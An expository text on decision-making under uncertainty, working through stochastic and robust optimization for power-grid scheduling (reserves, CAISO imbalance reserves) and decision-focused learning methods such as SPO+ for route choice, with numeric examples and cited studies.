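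To solve the problem, planners usually replace the full distribution with a list of scenarios, each with a probability. The program then has a separate correction for each scenario but only one first-stage plan, because the operator must choose that plan before knowing which scenario will occur. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, calls this requirement non-anticipativity, meaning that a decision may depend only on what the decision-maker has already observed.

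Suppose net demand in one hour will be either 80 or 120 megawatts (MW), with equal probability. Capacity committed in advance costs 30 per MW, whether or not the operator uses it. Capacity added later costs 100 per MW. If the operator commits *x* and demand is *D*, the correction costs *Q*(*x*, *D*) = 100 · max(*D* − *x*, 0).

| MW committed | Advance cost | Late cost if demand is 80 | Late cost if demand is 120 | Expected total |
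|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,400 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 120 | 3,600 | 0 | 0 | 3,600 |

A planner who treats the average demand of 100 MW as certain commits 100 MW and expects to pay 3,000. The expected cost is actually 4,000, because half the time the operator has to buy 20 MW late. Each MW committed beyond 80 costs 30 but saves an average of 50, because half the time it avoids a late purchase at 100. The best plan is to commit 120 MW, even though 40 MW will be idle on half of all days.

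### What the better plan and a better forecast are worth

The value of the stochastic solution is the difference in expected cost between planning on the average and planning on the whole distribution. Here it is 4,000 − 3,600 = 400, which the operator saves using the forecast it already has.

If the operator knew demand in advance, it would commit exactly 80 or 120 MW and pay 2,400 or 3,600, which averages 3,000. The best plan made without knowing demand costs 3,600, so the expected value of perfect information is 3,600 − 3,000 = 600. No forecast can be worth more than that to an operator who already uses that best plan.

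Both values depend on the price of late capacity.

| Late price per MW | Best commitment | Cost of planning on 100 MW | Cost of the best plan | Value of the stochastic solution | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 3,500 | 3,400 | 100 | 400 |
| 60 | anything from 80 to 120 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 | 600 |
| 100 | 120 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 600 |
| 200 | 120 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 1,400 | 600 |

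At a late price of 60, planning on the average does no harm, but a perfect forecast would still be worth 600. At 200, the mistake of planning on the average costs more than twice as much as not having a perfect forecast. A large forecast error therefore doesn't by itself show that an operator needs stochastic programming.

Real forecasts fall between these extremes. Suppose a new forecast classes each day as high or low and is right 80% of the time, with the late price back at 100. After a "high" forecast, the best commitment is still 120 MW, at a cost of 3,600. After a "low" forecast, an extra MW has only a 20% chance of being needed, so the operator should commit 80 MW and pay an average of 2,400 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 3,200. The average cost across all days is 3,400, so the forecast is worth 200.

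An operator who schedules for the new conditional average pays 4,000 after a "high" forecast (112 MW) and 3,280 after a "low" one (88 MW), or 3,640 on average. That is still slightly more than the operator would pay by ignoring the new forecast and committing 120 MW every day.

### Why one corrected forecast may not be enough

In this small example, an operator could keep a planning model with no uncertainty and enter 120, the newsvendor quantile, instead of 100. Er and Liu (2025), in *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation*, asked when such a corrected number exists for problems with several kinds of demand and several resources. They found simple cases in which it does not.

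One of their examples can be restated for a power grid. Two towns each have a local plant, and a third plant can supply either town. One town will need 3 units of power and the other none. The operator does not know which town will need the power, and both are equally likely. A unit of capacity costs 6 at the shared plant and less at either local plant, and one unit at each local plant costs 9 in total. Failing to supply a unit costs 30 in one town and 32 in the other.

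| Plan | Advance cost | Average cost of unmet demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units from each local plant | 13.5 | 46.5 | 60 |
| 3 units from each local plant | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 3 units from the shared plant | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The top row is the plan for average demand. Raising the forecast to 3 units in both towns lowers the cost to 27. The best plan costs 18, but no forecast leads to it, because the local plants are the cheapest way to supply each town for any demand known in advance. A planner who treats the forecast as certain therefore never picks the shared plant, which is worth using only because the operator doesn't know where the demand will be.

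Er and Liu also prove exactly when a single corrected forecast exists for every possible distribution of demand. Each resource that ever belongs in an optimal plan must be the cheapest option for at least one type of customer it can serve, and must cost no more than leaving that customer unserved. Power grids can easily fail to meet this condition, because operators keep some gas turbines and batteries ready to respond to surprises, even if other plants would be cheaper for any demand known in advance.

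The result covers capacities that can take any value, without on/off decisions or minimum running times. Those two constraints create the same difficulty in time that the two towns create in space. Suppose a shortfall of 100 MW will last four hours and is equally likely to start at 4 p.m. or 8 p.m., and a blackout would cost far more than preventing it. A slow plant must be booked in the morning for a fixed four-hour run, at 40 per MW. A battery that holds four hours of power costs 60 per MW to keep ready. If the operator knew the start time, the slow plant would always be cheaper, so an operator who planned for a single forecast would never choose the battery. But covering both periods with slow plants costs 8,000, while a battery that can cover either costs 6,000.

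When a transmission line is full, extra power on one side does not help customers on the other. The right amount of spare capacity therefore also depends on how demand and wind in different places vary together, which separate forecasts for each place do not show.

### Uncertain costs and uncertain constraints

Liu explains the difficulty by comparing versions of the two-stage problem that differ in where the uncertainty enters. In the easiest version, the uncertainty is in the cost of the first-stage decision, such as the price of coal that the operator will burn whatever happens. That cost is linear in the unknown, so a forecast of the average price is enough.

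An uncertain price for the correction is harder to plan for, because the operator can react to it. Suppose two fast plants are available late, and each will charge either 60 or 140 per MW, independently and with equal probability. Each charges 100 on average, but the operator can pick the cheaper one on the day. It will pay 140 only if both are expensive, so it pays 80 on average. Now suppose advance capacity costs 45 per MW. A planner using the average price of 100 would commit 120 MW, because each extra MW would seem to save 50. Each would actually save only 40, so the best commitment is 80 MW.

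When demand is uncertain, the unknown enters the constraint that supply must at least equal demand, and a plan made for average demand may fall short. Even if the operator can always buy its way out, the average of the correction costs is generally higher than the cost of correcting for average demand:

E[Q(x, D)] ≥ Q(x, E[D])

This is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the cost of correction is a convex function of demand, meaning that each further MW of demand costs at least as much to meet as the one before. With 100 MW committed, the average cost of correction (the left side) is 1,000, while the cost of correction at average demand (the right side) is 0. This is why the plan appeared to cost 3,000 but really cost 4,000.

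Liu, following Er and Liu, warns that taking the dual of a linear program does not make it safe to replace uncertain demand with its average. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value, in which the right-hand sides of the constraints become coefficients of the objective. Demand then appears in the objective like an uncertain cost, and its average might be enough if the dual variables were the same in every scenario. But here they measure the value of one more MW, which changes with the scenario. With 100 MW committed, an extra MW is worth 100 if demand is 120 MW and nothing if demand is 80 MW. Averaging demand before solving the dual loses this difference.

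### Reserves, chance constraints and worst cases

The oldest remedy is to plan on the forecast and hold spare capacity, called a reserve, above it. In the first example, a forecast of 100 MW plus a reserve of 20 MW gives the right plan. A reserve rule is easy to explain and to add to an existing market, but someone has to decide how much to hold and where. Location matters because spare capacity behind a full transmission line cannot reach the customers who need it.

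A chance constraint sets the margin through a probability. The operator requires that

P(D ≤ x) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the accepted risk of a shortfall, perhaps 5%. The method needs a reliable estimate of the tail of the distribution, where data are scarce. It also treats a shortfall of 1 MW the same as one of 1,000 MW. And a limit for each hour is weaker than it looks: if the risk is 5% in each of 24 hours and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one shortfall during the day is 71%. An operator who wants 95% safety for the whole day must put a joint constraint on all the hours, which is harder to compute.

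Robust optimization does without probabilities. The planner specifies a set *U* of outcomes and picks the plan whose worst cost within that set is lowest:

min over x in X of f(x) + max over ξ in U of Q(x, ξ)

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) recommends this approach for errors that follow no known distribution. The planner must still choose the set well, because the plan guarantees nothing for outcomes outside it, and a set that is too large makes the plan expensive.

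A budget of uncertainty keeps the set within reason. Suppose the grid has *N* regions, and demand *dᵢ* in region *i* can differ from its forecast *mᵢ* by at most *hᵢ*. The planner then adds a limit on the total deviation:

Σ |dᵢ − mᵢ| / hᵢ ≤ Γ

The set contains only the forecast when Γ = 0, and it allows every region to be at its worst at once when Γ = *N*. For 100 regions that can each be off by 10 MW, Γ = 100 means preparing for a total error of 1,000 MW. If each region were independently 10 MW too high or too low with equal probability, the standard deviation of the total would be only 100 MW. A budget of 20 allows a total error of 200 MW, or two standard deviations. But errors in neighbouring regions are rarely independent, because the same weather front hits them all, so the budget should be larger when regions tend to err in the same direction.

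Distributionally robust optimization lies between planning on one distribution and ignoring probabilities. The planner specifies a set of plausible distributions and minimizes the highest expected cost across the set. In the first example, suppose the operator knows only that the probability of high demand is between 0.1 and 0.25. At 0.25, the worst case, committing 80 MW has an expected cost of 2,400 + 0.25 × 4,000 = 3,400, which is less than the 3,600 for committing 120 MW. Plain robust optimization would still choose 120 MW, because it considers only the worst demand, 120 MW, at which committing 80 MW costs 6,400. The distributionally robust plan is less cautious, but it relies on the true distribution being in the set. Sometimes the parties cannot agree even on a range of probabilities, as on the Colorado River.

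Conformal prediction can build the set from past forecast errors. The planner takes any forecasting model and records its errors on days it was not trained on. With 99 such days and a target of 90%, the planner sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 18 MW and tomorrow's forecast is 100 MW, the set runs from 82 to 118 MW. As long as tomorrow is exchangeable with the past days, the set will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. Exchangeable roughly means that the order of the days carries no information. Caunhye and colleagues describe work by Patel and colleagues (2024) that makes such sets depend on the day's features and uses them in robust optimization.

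The guarantee holds on average over all days, so coverage can be well below 90% during heat waves, when a shortage would do the most harm. Fast growth in rooftop solar can also make last year's errors a poor guide to this year's. Caunhye and colleagues point out that the usual methods assume the forecast's inputs are correct, although weather data often describe a whole region when the planner needs conditions at one wind farm. Their method trains the forecasting model against worst-case errors in its inputs.

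### Tests on real grids

In *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013) tested robust scheduling on data from ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states. Their model fixes the on/off decisions a day ahead and lets dispatch adapt to the net demand that occurs at each location, within a budget of uncertainty. They compared this with scheduling for the forecast demand and adjusting the reserve requirement.

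In their simulations, the robust schedules were cheaper on average, and their costs varied much less and were less sensitive to which probability distribution the simulated demand followed. Planning for the worst case can lower the average cost, as the first example shows. When late power is expensive, the plan that is safest at a demand of 120 MW also has the lowest expected cost. The advantage therefore depends on the price of a shortage. The benchmark was a reserve rule, so the study does not show that robust scheduling beats a stochastic program with good scenarios.

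A two-stage model also understates the difficulty of the operator's task, because it assumes that the operator learns the whole day's demand at once. Operators actually learn demand hour by hour, and plants that can change output only slowly must already be running at a suitable level when demand surges. In *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015) built a robust model with a decision at each step. To keep it solvable, they restricted each plant's output to a simple linear function of the uncertainty revealed so far. On a power system with 2,736 network nodes, the model's schedules were significantly cheaper and more reliable than those from a model without uncertainty and from existing two-stage robust models.

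All these methods require the operator to replace its scheduling procedure. Morales, Muñoz and Pineda (2021), in *Prescribing net demand for two-stage electricity generation scheduling*, kept the procedure and changed the number that goes into it. In the markets they model, a forward step schedules the cheapest plants to meet forecast net demand, and a later balancing step corrects the errors. The forward step ignores what those corrections will cost. They replaced the forecast *L* with a prescribed value

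L̂ = q₀ + q₁L

and chose *q*₀ and *q*₁ to minimize the total cost of both steps on past data.

The training has to reproduce how the market will use the forecast. Morales and colleagues required the forward step to schedule plants in order of cost, as a real market would. When they dropped this requirement in a test with two plants, costs were 4% to 65% higher than with the ordinary forecast, because the training had relied on schedules that the market would never produce.

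They then tested the method on a simplified model of 28 European countries with real demand, wind, solar and hydropower data from 2020. With the ordinary forecast, the average cost was €5.09 million. A single pair of coefficients reduced this by 2.8%, and separate pairs for seven levels of net demand reduced it by 4.75%. Using the actual net demand instead of a forecast would have cut the cost by 33.6%, so the best version achieved about 14% of that saving.

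At low levels of net demand, the method raised the forecast so that the market scheduled more cheap, inflexible plants and needed less upward balancing, which is expensive. At high levels, it kept the forecast down. With the ordinary forecast, the market scheduled all 46 gigawatts of Germany's cheap, inflexible capacity, then had to cut that to about 30 gigawatts because the lines could not carry the rest. Part of the saving therefore came from compensating for a forward step that ignored the network's limits. In the two-plant test, limiting the line from the cheap plant to 30 MW raised the saving from 0.4% with unlimited lines to 30%.

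The model left out on/off decisions, minimum running times and limits on how fast output can change, and the researchers drew the plants' costs at random from set ranges, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real operator would save. But the study shows that some single numbers give a better plan than the average does, even if none gives the best plan. *Application-Driven Learning* (2021) extends the idea by training the demand forecast and the size of the reserve together to minimize the cost of the resulting dispatch.

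### Scenarios, computing time and over-caution

Critics of stochastic programming object that the plan is only as good as its list of scenarios. The list needs the most care where the operator cannot correct the plan later. Suppose that demand is 160 MW on 2% of days, but the highest demand on the planner's list is 120 MW. If the operator can buy late capacity at 100 per MW, the omission costs an average of 40 × 100 × 0.02 = 80 a day, and the operator can ignore it. If no late capacity is left and a blackout costs 10,000 per MW, the omission costs an average of 8,000 a day, far more than the 1,200 it would take to commit another 40 MW.

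One approach is to choose scenarios for the quality of the plan they lead to, rather than for how closely they resemble the full distribution. *Contextual Scenario Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Programming* (2025) describes a direct way to search for a small set of scenarios whose best plan also has a low cost under the full distribution. This search is a hard optimization problem with another nested inside it, and a small set may have several best plans that perform differently in practice. *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (2026) finds the best first-stage plan for each scenario on its own as a step towards shortening the list. According to Er and Liu, a 2023 study by Bertsimas and Mundru removed more than 90% of scenarios with comparable results.

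Shortening the list of possible days also partly addresses the objection about computing time. If net demand can go up or down in each of 24 hours, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible days. On/off decisions make the problem harder still, and the operator has to publish a schedule in time for the plants to start. Robust models don't require a list, but solving them means searching for the worst case.

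Prescribed forecasts require most of the computing in advance, so the daily schedule takes no longer to compute than before. In the European test, training one pair of coefficients took 35 minutes. Splitting the data into two levels of demand and keeping only the most representative fifth of it cut this to about three seconds, and the saving was still 4.1%. Forecasting a single number also requires less data than forecasting a joint distribution. In a test by Er and Liu based on hospital arrivals, a method that optimized directly over past demand needed about 20 times as much data to match the cost of their corrected forecast.

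Worst-case methods are the most open to the criticism of being too cautious. If the probability of high demand is only 5%, committing 80 MW costs 2,600 on average, while the robust plan of 120 MW still costs 3,600. A smaller budget of uncertainty reduces this extra cost, and an operator can choose the budget by simulating past days and comparing average costs. But the operator is then relying on past frequencies after all, which is reasonable for the ordinary errors in demand and wind that occur every day. Worst-case planning makes more sense for rare failures, because there is little past data about them.

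### What grid operators use

Most operators still plan on a point forecast with added reserves. *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties* (2026) notes that markets allow for uncertainty by modelling possible equipment failures and setting reserve requirements. According to Morales and colleagues, the usual reasons for keeping to a single forecast are that it is simpler, more transparent, requires less computation and is easier for market participants to accept. They also cite a 2018 study by Dvorkin and colleagues in which well-chosen reserve requirements made a European-style market almost as cost-efficient as one run by a full stochastic program.

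Staff at California's grid operator, CAISO, have long corrected its load forecast by hand. They can raise it so that the market software commits extra plants, and Morales and colleagues see this as an informal version of their method. In May 2026 CAISO added a more systematic margin when it opened its day-ahead market to other western utilities. Yes Energy's *CAISO EDAM and DAME* describes this margin, called imbalance reserves, as flexible capacity that the market buys a day ahead to cover differences between the day-ahead schedule and real-time conditions. Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO CEO ‘expects batteries to play an important role’* reports that CAISO tested it in parallel with the existing market for several months before the launch.

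A probabilistic forecast determines the size of the requirement. CAISO's *Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Business Requirements Specification* (2025) refers to a quantile regression model, the same technique that set staffing levels for the emergency department. The choice of quantile has been controversial. CAISO's own market monitor, DMM, supported a lower requirement in its *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* and advised CAISO to be ready to go below the 90th percentile of net-load uncertainty if early results were inefficient.

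The disagreement is mainly about the cost of a shortage. The formula for the value of these reserves assumes that running short would cost at least $247 per megawatt-hour, because CAISO would have to break its rules on emergency reserves. CAISO DMM's *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* calls this unlikely, since the real-time market exists to resolve such differences and has other ways to do so.

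Under the newsvendor rule, the amount of reserve worth buying depends heavily on that number. At the 90th percentile, the last unit of reserve is needed 10% of the time, so at a shortage cost of $247 it is worth $24.70. If other sources could cover a shortage for $100, reserve priced at $24.70 would be worth buying only up to about the 75th percentile, even though the forecast of net demand would be the same.

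Sharing plants over a wider area also reduces the need for reserves, because demand and wind forecasts for different places are not all wrong at the same time. Howland (2026) reports in *Market reforms bolster grid, may lower costs this winter* that US federal regulators expect better coordination among western grids to help offset low hydropower output from the Colorado River basin this winter. Like the shared plant between the two towns, a connection between regions can be worth paying for even if no single forecast would justify it.

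## Choosing routes from predicted travel times

A driver can take either of two routes to work. The first always takes 30 minutes, and today the second will take 28. If a model predicts 31 minutes for the second route, it is off by only 3 minutes, but a driver who relies on it will take the slower route. The driver would choose the faster route using a model that predicts 15 minutes, even though that prediction is off by 13.

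Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging such forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Let *c* be the list of true travel times, one for each road, and ĉ the list of predicted times. A route *w* is a list with a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for every other road, so its travel time is the product *c* · *w*. Let w*(ĉ) be the route that looks fastest under the forecast. The decision loss is then

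ℓ(ĉ, c) = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

This is the true time of the chosen route minus the true time of the fastest one. It is 2 minutes for the first model and 0 for the second. It is a form of regret, which measures how much worse a decision turns out than the best choice in hindsight.

The driver's problem is easier than the grid operator's in that the driver needs to know only the average travel time on each road, given the day's conditions. These averages are enough because a route's total travel time is the sum of the times on its roads, and the driver has to commit to a route and cannot change it later. The difficulty is deciding how to train a model that cannot predict every average correctly.

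### Which errors change the route

The two predicted times can be shown as a point on a chart, with one route's time on each axis. A diagonal line marks the points where both routes take equally long. The first route is faster on one side of the line and the second on the other. A prediction on the same side as the true times leads to the faster route, however far it is from them.

A larger road network divides the space of travel times into more regions, one for each route that can be fastest. Each region is a cone, meaning it contains every positive multiple of each of its points. For example, doubling all travel times doesn't change which route is fastest. Liu explains that predictions in the same cone lead to the same decision, so an error leads to a slower route only if it moves the prediction into a different cone.

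*Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a choice between two items worth 2.5 and 3. Predicting values of 1.5 and 3 gives a squared error of 1 and leads to the right choice. Predicting 2.5 and 2 gives the same squared error but leads to choosing the item worth 0.5 less. Predicting 1.5 and 4 gives a squared error of 2 and still leads to the right choice.

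Some errors in predicted travel times cannot change which route is chosen. If every route crosses the same bridge, an error in the bridge's predicted time changes every route's total by the same amount. Overestimating the time on a road that the fastest route avoids can only make the alternatives look slower.

The time lost because of a forecast error is also never more than the error itself. If a forecast leads a driver to choose route A when route B is faster, it must have predicted that A would take no longer than B, so its errors on the roads the routes don't share must add up to at least the true difference in travel time. In the opening example, an error of 3 minutes caused a loss of 2 minutes. A very accurate forecast therefore guarantees a good decision, but an inaccurate one may also lead to a good decision.

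### A good fit that crosses in the wrong place

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions than a less accurate one when neither can fit the truth everywhere. Suppose the first route still takes 30 minutes, while the second takes 20 + 0.01*x*⁴ minutes, where *x* is a traffic index equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The second route is faster when *x* is below 5.62.

The straight line with the smallest average squared error is 8*x*, which reaches 30 at *x* = 3.75. When *x* is between 3.75 and 5.62, which happens on about 19% of days, a driver who trusts the line takes the slower route. The average loss over all days is 0.9 minutes. More data cannot reduce it, because 8*x* is already the most accurate line.

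Lowering the line by 15 minutes, to 8*x* − 15, raises its typical error (the root mean square) from 13 minutes to 20, and on quiet days it predicts a negative travel time. But the lowered line reaches 30 minutes at *x* = 5.625, so the driver takes the faster route practically every day.

Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with two roads and 20 past observations. Ordinary regression lines follow the data closely but cross far from the point where the faster road changes. The lines trained on decision loss look nothing like the data, yet their predictions identify the faster road in all 20 cases. Any pair of lines that crosses within a narrow range does equally well, so many different slopes and heights give the same decision loss.

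The same reasoning applies to choosing which data to collect. In Liu's version of the example, observations far from the crossing point mostly improve predictions for days when the choice is already clear. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this idea when observations are expensive, collecting a new one only if the predicted costs are close to a boundary between decisions.

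### Training on a loss without a slope

Most modern models learn by gradient descent. The computer calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The decision loss usually has no such direction. If the prediction for the second route falls from 31 minutes to 30.9, the driver still takes the first route and the loss is still 2. The loss drops to 0 only when the prediction falls below 30. Its slope is zero on either side of that jump and undefined at the jump.

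Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced the decision loss with a surrogate, a loss that is easier to minimize and that should lead to similar decisions. They call it SPO+:

ℓ⁺(ĉ, c) = max over routes w of (c − 2ĉ) · w + 2ĉ · w*(c) − c · w*(c)

SPO+ replaces parts of the decision loss with simpler expressions that are at least as large, so it is never below the decision loss. It is also convex in the prediction, so gradient descent on a linear model cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

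In the two-route example, if the prediction is fixed at 30 for the first route and is *t* for the second, the formula simplifies to the larger of 2*t* − 58 and 0.

| Prediction for the second route | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 169 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 31 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 | 144 | 2 | 22 |

SPO+ rises steadily as the forecast increases beyond 29 minutes, so its slope always shows which way to adjust a bad prediction. It also penalizes a forecast of 29.5 minutes, which picks the right route but only narrowly. In this example, the penalty is zero only if the forecast puts the faster route ahead by at least 1 minute, half of its true 2-minute lead.

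Each training step requires solving one more route problem, with travel times 2ĉ − *c*, or twice the predicted time minus the true time. If the prediction for the second route is 31, the adjusted times are 30 for the first route and 2 × 31 − 28 = 34 for the second. The first route has the shorter adjusted time, although the second is truly faster, so training lowers the prediction for the second route and raises it for the first. If the truly fastest route had also had the shortest adjusted time, the step would have left the predictions unchanged.

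Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimizing SPO+ gives the average travel times, and therefore the best decisions, under certain conditions, mainly that travel times vary continuously and are distributed symmetrically around their average. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Heyuan Liu and Grigas, 2021) added bounds on the decision loss that can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

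The symmetry condition matters for roads, where long delays are more common than equally large time savings. Suppose the second route takes 25 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth. Its average is 32, so the first route, at 30, is the better choice. Minimizing the average SPO+ loss gives a prediction of 27.5 for the second route, so the driver takes the route that is slower on average. Ordinary regression would predict 32, and the driver would take the first route.

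Other methods smooth the decision itself. One adds random noise to the predicted times and averages the loss over the resulting routes, so the loss falls gradually as the prediction improves. If the noise in the two-route example has a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a prediction of 31 minutes leads to the faster route 31% of the time, for an average loss of 1.38, and a prediction of 30.5 minutes leads to it 40% of the time, for an average loss of 1.20. Another method adds a small curved penalty to the route problem, so that the solution shifts gradually from one route to another.

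A computer can also learn a loss from examples. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) describes a method by Shah and colleagues that does the heavy computation before training. For each past case, it calculates the decision loss of many possible predictions and fits a simple function to the results. The model then trains with that function as its loss.

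Training with SPO+ takes a lot of computation because it solves an optimization problem for every past case on each pass through the data. With 1,000 past days and 100 passes, that means solving about 100,000 problems, which is quick for a single driver but slow for a fleet of delivery vans. In *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Mandi, Demirović and colleagues (2020) found that training on a relaxed problem, which drops the requirement that choices be all-or-nothing, often works well enough.

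Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues solve the full problem only occasionally and keep its dual variables, which measure how much a little more of each scarce resource would improve the result. Between solves, they train the model to favour options whose predicted value exceeds the value of the resources those options use. On two kinds of problem, this matched or beat the leading methods while solving the full problem far less often.

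### Tests on simulated roads

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on a square grid of 25 intersections and 40 roads. A traveller goes from the north-west corner to the south-east corner, moving only south or east, so there are 70 possible routes. Each road's travel time depended on five features through a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The relationship was a straight line at degree 1 and became more curved as the degree increased. In half of the tests, they also multiplied each time by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

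The experiment compared four models. Three were linear, trained to minimize SPO+, squared error and absolute error respectively. The fourth was a random forest, which can fit curved relationships. The training sets had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. Each combination of settings was simulated 50 times, and the decision loss was measured on 10,000 new cases.

At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear models performed about equally well, though the one trained on squared error did slightly better when the data were noisy. From degree 4 up, SPO+ generally did best. With 1,000 cases at degrees 6 and 8, it clearly beat the random forest, which beat the linear model trained on squared error. With 5,000 cases, the random forest did about as well as SPO+. A planner with plenty of data could therefore get most of the benefit of SPO+ by replacing the linear model with a more flexible one.

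*Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) compares the regret of a wider set of methods on randomly generated linear programs, a shortest-path problem and a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit within given limits. Lower regret is better.

| What training minimizes or rewards | Random linear programs | Knapsack | Shortest path |
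|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.136 | 0.103 | 0.144 |
| SPO+ | 0.015 | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Loss smoothed by random noise (PFYL) | 0.017 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Contrast with stored solutions (NCE) | 0.025 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Predictions inside the right cone (CaVE) | 0.017 | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| Contrast with neighbouring solutions (LAVA) | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.060 |

Training on SPO+ instead of squared error cut regret by 89% on the random linear programs and by 64% on the shortest path, but by only 20% on the knapsack. Two of the decision-focused methods did worse than squared error on the knapsack, and one of them did no better than squared error on the shortest path. The choice of surrogate can therefore matter as much as the choice to train for decisions. LAVA, the method the paper proposes, came close to SPO+ on all three tasks. It took about a thirtieth as long to train as SPO+ on the random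 linear programs and the knapsack, and 70% as long on the shortest path.

In their survey, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues assembled a larger benchmark, with eleven methods and seven problems. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues cite it as evidence that decision-focused methods make better decisions than the standard approach in a variety of settings. But five of the seven problems use a linear forecasting model. For the shortest path problem, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues say they deliberately kept the model simple to see how the methods perform when predictions are inaccurate, although a neural network with more layers could have predicted better. The benchmark therefore shows how to get the most from a simple model, but not whether to use one.

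In other tests, accuracy-trained models have performed about as well as decision-focused ones. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues describe a study of delivery routes in which decision-focused learning brought no advantage. The researchers who ran it blamed the small data set of fewer than 200 cases.

Portfolio choice is another such task. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiments, the relationship had to be much more strongly curved there than on the road grid before SPO+ pulled ahead. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) explains that accurate predictions are more directly tied to good decisions in portfolio problems. In its tests of training on mixtures of prediction loss and decision loss, those with more weight on prediction loss did better on the portfolio task. The paper's own method of combining the two losses beat the alternatives on four of five test problems.

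### When ordinary estimation is better

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent the truth, minimizing squared error gives the average travel times, which lead to the best routes. This result supports ordinary forecasting because SPO+ can at most match it. Their proof that SPO+ works also assumes an unrestricted model, so it doesn't explain why SPO+ should do better when the model is too simple, and they rely on experiments to support that claim.

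With limited data, training a model to forecast travel times accurately and then choosing the best route from its forecasts can work better than training it to minimize decision loss directly. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2022) showed in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that when the model is well specified, the loss from the first method can shrink much faster as data grows.

This is partly because small forecasting errors add very little travel time on average. Suppose the true gap between two routes is equally likely to be anywhere from −20 to 20 minutes, and the forecast of the gap is always *e* minutes too high. The driver picks the slower route only if the true gap is between −*e* and 0, which happens with probability *e*/40. The driver loses an average of *e*/2 minutes on those days, so the average over all days is *e*²/80. An error of 4 minutes adds 0.2 minutes a day, and an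 error of 2 minutes adds only 0.05.

*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves that this holds for linear programs in general if the costs are smoothly distributed and the errors are small. The decision loss jumps in each individual case, but its average grows with the square of the error. The formula includes only errors at the boundaries between cones, with more weight on boundaries where the decision changes more. In simulations with three shapes of feasible set, the measured exponent was between 1.98 and 2.02.

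The other reason is how each method uses its data. Suppose a planner wants to find the traffic level at which the faster route changes. A regression uses all *n* past days to estimate that level, so its error is typically proportional to 1/√*n*. The loss grows with the square of this error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

A method that minimizes decision loss directly can learn much less from each day. To compare two candidate levels a distance δ apart, it can use only the days that fall between them, because on all other days both lead to the same route. The true difference in average loss is about δ², while the random noise in the measured difference is about √(δ/*n*). The noise exceeds the difference when δ is below about *n*^(−1/3), so the method cannot tell such close candidates apart. Its loss therefore shrinks only in proportion to *n*^(−2/3). With 1,000 past days, ignoring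 constant factors, the loss is 0.01 for the direct method and 0.001 for the regression.

This argument applies to the decision loss itself, but SPO+ also uses a prediction's distance from a boundary, so it isn't necessarily as slow.

Elmachtoub, Lam, Zhang and Zhao (2023) found a similar result for nonlinear costs in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. If the model is well specified and there is enough data, estimating its parameters in the ordinary way and then optimizing beats choosing the parameters that would have given the lowest cost. The ordinary method is also less likely to produce regret above any given level.

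In the stock problem, suppose demand is normally distributed and the best order is its 0.75 quantile. One planner estimates the mean and standard deviation from past demand and calculates the quantile. Another picks the order that would have cost the least over past days, which is the 0.75 quantile of the past data. Both approach the right order as data accumulate, but the second planner's estimate varies more because it doesn't use the known shape of the distribution, and the average excess cost is about 51% higher in large samples. If demand is not normal, the first planner generally settles on the wrong order, while the second still approaches the right one.

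Which side is right in practice depends on whether the model's simplicity or noise in the data causes the larger error. More data cannot remove the error from an overly simple model, such as the 0.9 minutes a day lost by using the straight line. Training for decisions helps most when this error is large, there are enough data to control the noise, and the planner has a reason to keep the model simple. If a flexible model can capture the relationship, or if data are scarce, ordinary estimation is the better first choice. As with nurse rosters and stock orders, planners can settle the choice by testing both methods on new data.

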